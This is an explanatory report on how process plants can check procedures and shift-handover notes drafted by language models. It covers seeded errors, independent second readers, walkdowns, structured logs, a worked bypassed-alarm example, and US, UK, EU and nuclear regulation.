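Airport screening software sometimes adds an image of a weapon to the scan of a bag to keep screeners alert, because people tend to miss things they rarely find. Cymek (2024) describes the practice in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, but gives no figures for how much it helps.

The same reasoning applies to good machine drafts. A reviewer who hasn't found a serious error for three months may stop expecting one. Seeded errors would give that reviewer something to find, and would also let the plant estimate how many real errors remain:

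estimated real errors = real errors found ÷ share of seeded errors found

Suppose reviewers find 14 of 20 seeded errors (70%) and 7 real ones. If they catch real errors at the same rate, there were about 10 real errors, so about 3 remain. But with only 20 seeds, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 46% to 88%, which would leave about 1 to 8 real errors.

The estimate is also accurate only if seeded errors are as hard to find as real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants flagged 82% of wrong digits or spellings but only 31% of figures that violated a definition. If a plant seeded only wrong digits and its reviewers found 7 real errors of the harder kind, it would estimate a total of about 9 when the true number was probably nearer 23. Seeds should therefore also include deleted facts and missing conditions.

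Seeding errors is dangerous because someone might act on one. For a procedure awaiting approval, the software can hold the document, reveal the seeded errors once the reviewer has finished, and restore the original text. Someone still has to confirm that every seeded error is gone. Seeding a live handover note is too risky because the next shift needs it within minutes. Supervisors could practise on last month's notes instead, though they would know it was practice and might read more carefully than usual.

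### Second readers

The usual argument for a second signature is that two readers catch more errors than one. If each catches 70% of errors and they work independently, together they should catch 91%, because each misses 30%, and 30% of 30% is 9%.

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone, and the others received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected, with its findings marked. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session and then omitted 5 defects.

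Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those 5 defects, and students working alone found 4.2. Yet both groups spent about the same time on each picture and looked at around 90% of it. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students working after the robot kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they saw. The Berlin students similarly opened the right readings but missed the contradiction.

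Another possible explanation is that students working after the robot missed defects because they had stopped expecting any. They had found nothing new for about an hour, while students working alone had been finding about 19 defects in every block of 80 pictures. The result is also less certain than the reported p-value of 0.029 suggests, because that value seems to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.07.

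The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and its human partner found about 3 of the 5 it missed, bringing the total to 98%. Students working alone found about 80%. The experiment therefore supports having a person review a good machine's work, though that person may catch less than their solo performance would suggest.

Experiments with two human inspectors have had mixed results. Cymek had people search simulated X-ray images for rare targets. When partners could not see each other's marks, one person found 40% of the targets and a pair found 71%, slightly more than the 65% expected from two independent searchers. Pairs also made more false marks than individuals, 3.0 compared with 1.6 over 320 images.

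In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks from a partner who seemed excellent but then stopped marking anything. They found 3.05 of the 9 unmarked targets, almost the same as the 3.21 found by people working alone, but they spent less time on each image than the first inspectors, 7.0 seconds compared with 8.9.

Two earlier studies that Cymek reviews are closer to plant work. In one, people checked a document that somebody else had already reviewed. They spent less time and missed more errors only when the first reviewer was highly reliable. In the other, people did quality control for a simulated chemical process alongside two other tasks. They checked much less if they could see a reliable partner's results, but as much as people working alone if they couldn't. In both cases, pairs still found more faults than individuals. A supervisor at shift change also has several tasks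 at once, so the chemical-process study may be a better guide than the X-ray task.

### When is a second reader independent?

Hiding the first reader's comments prevents one kind of dependence, but two people who read the same draft against the same log will still share its gaps. Suppose a fifth of the errors in handover notes are facts that appear in neither the draft nor the log. Both readers miss all of these. If each catches 87.5% of the other errors, each catches 70% overall, as before. Together they catch

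0.8 × (1 − 0.125²) ≈ 79%

That is well short of the 91% expected from independent readers, and no number of extra readers could get past 80%.

A second reader helps most when they use different evidence from the first. One supervisor could compare the note with the log while another uses the permit and bypass registers to list what the note should contain. For a procedure, the engineer could check the limits against the manuals while an operator checks the steps against the plant. This takes more effort than a countersignature because both people have to do a check of their own.

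A language model could be an inexpensive second reader, and it can compare hundreds of log entries without getting bored. But the AI explanations that Irons and colleagues tested show how misleading a persuasive second opinion can be. Participants believed that a different AI had checked each answer, when the same model had produced both the answers and the explanations. The researchers had also told the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes produced arguments against wrong ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a good checking tool would work.

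To be reasonably independent, a second model should have records that the first one did not use and an instruction to find problems. A model from another company may help, but both models could still misread the same ambiguous abbreviation. The additional records matter most, because a second model that sees only the same incomplete log can't identify what is missing from it.

How the tool presents its findings probably matters too. A verdict such as "No problems found" encourages the supervisor to stop checking, while a message such as "Permit 4417 is open. Where does the note mention it?" directs them to the evidence. The plant could test the tool on drafts with deliberate errors before relying on it, and show its findings only after the supervisor has checked the draft independently.

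### Checking at the equipment

In a walkdown, an operator takes a draft procedure to the equipment and goes through it step by step without operating anything. The operator finds each valve, reads its tag, and checks whether a person could reach it and do the steps in the order given. Because the operator compares the draft with the plant itself, a walkdown can expose an error that also appears in every document the draft was based on.

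No controlled experiment seems to have measured how many errors walkdowns catch, so the case for them rests on the kinds of error they can reveal. An operator who follows the pipe would see that pump A's drain runs to the closed tank instead of the flare. The operator would not discover that a pressure limit is wrong unless the correct limit is marked on the equipment, and might not notice a missing gas test.

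Walkdowns can take hours, so people will be tempted to skip them. A plant could require one for every new procedure and every change to an isolation, and leave wording changes to desk review. Someone also has to enter the corrections in the master document, or they will stay on the operator's copy, as they did at Fredericia. For a handover note, reviewers have time to visit only a few items, such as a new isolation or a temporary repair.

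### Structured logs and face-to-face handover

A structured log has separate fields for matters such as open permits, isolations and switched-off alarms. Its main advantage is that required fields help reviewers notice omissions. In free text, no mention of switched-off alarms could mean that there are none or that nobody thought of them. Reviewers can tell these cases apart if the operator has to list the alarms or enter "none".

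Fields also give the drafting software clearer input. But they take time to fill in, people can enter "none" out of habit, and some observations, such as a strange smell, may not fit any field. So the log still needs space for free text, and the software needs an instruction to use that text.

Talking face to face lets the incoming shift ask about things missing from the note, and the outgoing supervisor may notice a gap while explaining it. The conversation is less useful if both people just read the draft aloud, because they then discuss only what it covers. The crews on Piper Alpha talked about pump A, but nobody mentioned the missing valve.

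A short list of fixed questions would help. Before opening the note, the incoming supervisor could ask what is isolated, what is switched off, what changed during the shift and what the outgoing supervisor is unsure about. This would take a few minutes while both crews are on site. HSE's guidance favours such conversations, but it isn't an experimental result, and the benefit for machine-drafted notes is untested.

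### A handover with a bypassed alarm

Suppose at 02.10 the high-level alarm on drum 207, which separates liquid from gas ahead of a compressor, keeps sounding although the level is normal. The panel operator bypasses the alarm so it can no longer sound, records this in the bypass register, and then types in the log: "Drum 207 level transmitter playing up. Instrument tech called. Field readings hourly."

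The drafting software has the log, the alarm list and the work orders, but not the bypass register. It writes:

> The level transmitter on drum 207 is faulty. The night shift has called an instrument technician and is reading the level in the field every hour. There are no active alarms on the drum.

Every sentence in the note is true, but it leaves out the bypass, and its last sentence makes the drum sound safer than it is. If the day shift stops taking the hourly readings and the level rises, liquid could reach the compressor with no warning in the control room.

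| Time | Measure | Would it expose the bypass? |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks earlier | Seeded errors | Not directly. Practice with deleted facts might have taught the supervisor to open the register. |
| 02.10 | Structured log | Yes, if the log has a required field for bypasses and the operator fills it in. |
| 05.35 | Supervisor's own list | Yes, if the supervisor knows about the bypass and remembers it. |
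| 05.40 | Warning | A general one probably wouldn't. One that names the bypass register might. |
| 05.45 | Sentence links | No. The last sentence links to an alarm list that really is empty. |
| 05.45 | List of unused log entries | No. The note uses the log entry, which never mentioned the bypass. |
| 05.50 | Accountability | Only if it leads the supervisor to open the register. |
| 05.55 | Second reader or second model | Not from the log alone. Yes, if the reader or model starts from the register. |
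| 06.00 | Face-to-face handover | Yes, if someone asks what is switched off and the outgoing shift knows. |
| 06.40 | Visit to the drum | Probably not. The gauge looks normal, and the operator set the bypass in the control system. |

The plant could also fix this before anyone reads the note by having ordinary software copy every open bypass from the register into a set section, so that a language model doesn't decide which ones matter. If the operator had forgotten to enter the bypass in the register, that section would omit it too. The plant would then need a list taken directly from the control system, or the operator who switched the alarm off would have to tell the day shift.

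## What do regulators require when a machine drafts the text?

Regulators require procedures to be accurate whether a person or a machine drafts them. None of the main US, British or EU rules appears to require plants to label their internal procedures or handover notes as machine-drafted. EU law includes a provision on automation bias, but it won't apply before December 2027 and probably won't cover most drafting tools.

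Keeping procedures accurate and approved, having a competent person oversee an AI system, and disclosing that a machine wrote a text are separate duties, and meeting one doesn't satisfy the others. A plant that labels a procedure "AI-generated" is still at fault if step 6 names the wrong valve.

### Keeping procedures accurate

In the United States, the process safety rule (29 CFR 1910.119) applies to sites with large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals. *Operating Procedures* (2004), part of a Department of Energy handbook, reproduces the rule's paragraph (f), which requires the employer to provide clear written instructions for each phase of operation. The instructions must agree with the plant's process safety information, its records of chemicals, technology and equipment. The employer must also certify every year that the procedures are current and accurate. The Environmental Protection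 Agency has a parallel rule, which the website CustomsMobile reprints. Both rules place the duty on the company, regardless of who or what wrote the text.

OSHA (1994), which enforces the process safety rule, told a consultancy that a company can certify its procedures without reviewing them that year, as long as it has established that they include every modification to the plant and that nothing else has changed.

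The consultancy had asked about procedures that were accurate to begin with. If the first reviewer of a machine draft misses a wrong valve number and nobody changes the equipment, the company could certify the error year after year without anyone reading the step again. A human error could persist the same way, but software can redraft two hundred procedures in a month, and the company would then rely heavily on a single round of reviews. The rule also requires companies to manage changes to procedures, so a plant has to treat a machine rewrite as a change.

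OSHAcademy, a training provider, recommends in *Operating Procedures Review* that both engineering staff and operating personnel review procedures to make sure they are accurate and practical. This is only advice, but following it would mean that two groups with different knowledge check a machine draft.

In Britain, HSE asks for procedures that are accurate, usable and up to date. In its guidance on shift handover, it holds outgoing and incoming staff jointly responsible for the exchange, and treats a handover as higher risk when someone has overridden a safety system, as on drum 207. Both sets of guidance apply whether a person or a machine drafts the text. But HSE assumes in the handover guidance that outgoing staff have gone back over the shift, and machine drafting lets them skip that review.

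### Overseeing the AI system

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

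These articles rest on the assumption that a trained and aware person will catch the machine's errors. Vicente and Matute's experiments suggest that awareness may not be enough. Article 14 requires separate checks by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. Systems already on the market by the relevant date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Vendors often replace the language model inside a product, and it is unclear whether that counts as a significant change.

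### Is a drafting tool high-risk?

At most plants, drafting software probably doesn't count as high-risk AI under European Union (2024). The entry for critical infrastructure covers AI used as a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. That could include a power station or a gas network, but refineries and chemical plants aren't on the list. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as pressure equipment, are also unlikely to apply, because drafting software isn't normally part of the equipment.

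At a power station, the outcome depends on whether the drafting tool counts as a safety component. Under the 2026 amendments, a system qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, efficiency or convenience don't qualify. A vendor could call a drafting tool user assistance, but if the tool leaves a bypassed alarm out of a handover note, that failure could hurt somebody.

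The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples from draft guidelines, but none of them is a tool for drafting procedures or handover notes. Several examples favour the vendor because the system is not classed as high-risk. A system that warns grid controllers of a likely outage is not high-risk, because it only adds to their options and other safeguards exist. Software that manages trouble tickets for digital infrastructure, a task similar to sorting condition reports, is not high-risk either.

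The Commission, however, classes a real-time translation tool as high-risk when transport staff need it to communicate between a control centre and drivers. The tool only produces language, but people act on that language at once and safety depends on it. A power station's handover note is more like these translations than a procedure is, because a procedure goes through approval first.

The examples for electricity grids are also hard to reconcile. A system that detects anomalies to support decisions on critical functions, such as shutdown, is high-risk, but one that detects anomalies for an operator to check is not.

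The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the category as narrow. A system within it can still avoid being classed as high-risk if it only does preparatory work and poses no significant risk, but the supplier must document that assessment. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* are a draft, open for consultation until 23 July 2026, so they could change.

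Some of these exemptions rest on slightly circular reasoning. The Commission treats a tool as less dangerous partly because a person checks its output, but once the tool is exempt, Article 14 no longer requires the supplier to help that person check it well.

One duty does apply to ordinary drafting tools. Article 4 requires companies that supply or use AI to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning their understanding of how to use it. The European Union weakened this duty in 2026, so companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. A short course on how the drafting software works might satisfy the duty, even if nobody tested whether supervisors caught more errors afterwards.

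### The nuclear regulators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) doesn't appear to have a specific rule for machine-drafted procedures. Its existing quality rules, in Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, require authorised people to review procedures that affect quality and approve them before release. These rules apply to a machine draft as to any other, and they depend on the reviewer being able to judge whether the draft is adequate.

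The NRC also has guidance on human factors, which Stein summarises. NUREG-0711, its model for reviewing control-room designs and similar systems, calls for a justification of what to automate and evidence that operators can take over when the automation fails. For machine-drafted documents, that would mean showing that engineers can still search the records and write an evaluation without the tool. NUREG-2261, the NRC's AI strategy for 2023 to 2027, deals mainly with preparing the agency's own staff and organisation.

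The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international nuclear safety standards, published guidance on deploying AI in the nuclear industry in 2025. According to Stein, it covers human factors, the need to let users examine an AI system's reasoning, and matching the level of control to the risk. The guidance is advisory, and national regulators decide what is binding.

Stein worries that reviewers will slowly grow used to the AI's output and check it less carefully, which testing at launch can't show. Stein proposes tracking how often reviewers accept or change the output, and how many deliberately planted errors they find in blind tests, over the years a system is in use. Neither the NRC nor the IAEA seems to require this.

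The NRC is still discussing how far AI should change operations. The abstract for *Me, Myself, and AI*, a session at the NRC's 2026 conference, starts from the premise that AI and autonomous technologies "redefine operational boundaries". The abstract is not a statement of NRC policy.

### Distance from the control loop

One of the speakers, Bye (2026), rejected that premise in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, arguing that the industry should first define the boundaries and then decide what to require of the AI within each. Bye is chief scientist at the institute in Halden that tested Claude Opus 4.1 on reliability analysis.

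Bye draws the main boundary around the control loop, which contains everything that directly influences the state of the plant in real time, including the operators. A controller that holds a tank level is inside it, and so is software that advises operators on a fault. Maintenance planning, design work and reviews of past events are outside. Oversight should be easier outside the loop because people have more time to consider the consequences. But Bye warns that work done there can leave hidden faults that emerge later, and that a tool moves inside the loop if a plant starts using it to advise operators online.

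By this test, drafting a procedure happens outside the loop. Drafting a handover note is a borderline case, because the next shift may act on the note within minutes. That supports stricter checks on the software that drafts handover notes, or at least on what it writes about isolations and bypasses.

How far a document is from the control loop is a better guide to how much time people have to check it than to how much harm an error can do. A wrong step in an emergency procedure may sit in a file for five years and then mislead a crew that has no time to question it.

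Bye points out that a model that is right 94% of the time may be good enough for some jobs but not for nuclear process control, where the acceptable failure rate is around one in a million. If reviewers caught 70% of that model's errors, 1.8% of its answers would still be wrong. But human-written documents also have an error rate far above one in a million, which is one reason plants have relief valves and automatic shutdowns. A fairer standard for a drafting tool is that the reviewed text be at least as accurate as the text it replaces, with those protections still in place.

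Bye also once reviewed a machine draft. To save time, Bye gave the paper's abstract to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for the full paper. Copilot's draft concluded that AI redefines operational boundaries. On reflection, Bye disagreed and discarded the whole draft. Rejecting its main claim took someone with a view of the subject, and correcting individual sentences would not have fixed the argument.

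### Testing the tool and its reviewers

Regulators that want proof that a drafting tool works need some agreement on what to test. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework from Idaho National Laboratory, though it is not a legal requirement. The paper lists procedure development among the emerging uses of language models in nuclear power.

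GAINE divides a model's life cycle into four phases: data, development, deployment and monitoring. In each phase, developers can ask whether they built the system correctly (verification), whether it does its job (validation) and how it compares with alternatives or earlier versions (benchmarking). Software can do some of these checks and people have to do others. Counting the two separately gives 24 kinds of check, though a low-risk tool may need only a few of them.

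The validation questions could apply to a handover tool like this:

| Phase | What GAINE asks | What a plant could test |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Do the data represent real use? | Whether the sample logs include messy shifts as well as quiet ones |
| Development | Does the model do the task correctly? | Whether its notes mention every open bypass |
| Deployment | Does the system work for users on real tasks? | Whether supervisors find seeded errors in practice notes within ten minutes |
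| Monitoring | Does it still work for them? | Whether they find as many a year later |

The tests in the last column are illustrations and are not part of GAINE. The framework helps developers decide which kinds of check they need and when, but leaves the specific measures to later guidance. In most of its human checks, people judge the model. A plant could therefore follow GAINE without measuring how many errors its reviewers miss, though it could choose to include that under deployment and monitoring.

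Boring and colleagues also warn that evaluation cannot make up for a poorly understood workflow. For a handover tool, that means finding out what supervisors learn from compiling notes by hand before automating the task.

### Disclosing that a machine wrote the text

Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, does not require visible labels on internal plant documents. According to the European Commission, organisations must disclose that text is AI-written when they publish it on matters of public interest without human review or editorial control. This does not cover a procedure or handover note that stays inside the plant, but it could cover a public notice about a gas release if nobody reviewed it.

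Two other parts of the article apply to suppliers. The first requires them to tell people dealing directly with an AI system that it is one, unless this is obvious. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* lists an exception for internal assistants used by properly trained staff. The second requires suppliers to mark AI-generated text in a way that software can detect, except for routine editing that doesn't substantially alter the meaning. Suppliers with older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A drafting tool may therefore put a mark in a handover note that the incoming shift won't see.

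The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 are not binding. The European Commission (2026) approved their content on 20 July but said they would apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages. The duties in Article 50 don't depend on that adoption.

### California's police reports

California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, makes AI labelling compulsory for one type of working document, the police report. When an officer uses AI to write all or part of an official report, the report must include a disclosure that names the program. The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the program and what video or audio the program used.

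The European law requires no label on a public-interest text if someone has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility for it, whereas the California law requires the label even after the officer has checked every line. The California label may be useful to courts and defence lawyers, but it doesn't identify which sentences the machine wrote, and nobody has shown that such labels help reviewers catch errors.

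The signature requirement would be harder to apply in a plant, because a shift supervisor signs for valves that other people closed and can't check the draft against memory, as an officer who attended an incident can.

Keeping first drafts looks more useful. Suppose a plant compares 100 old handover notes with the shift records and finds 40 errors in the first drafts, 14 of which remain in the signed notes. Its reviewers removed 65% of the errors the comparison could find. Any error that appears only in the signed version was introduced during editing. To count omissions, the plant would also have to keep the log, permit register and bypass register as they stood at the time.
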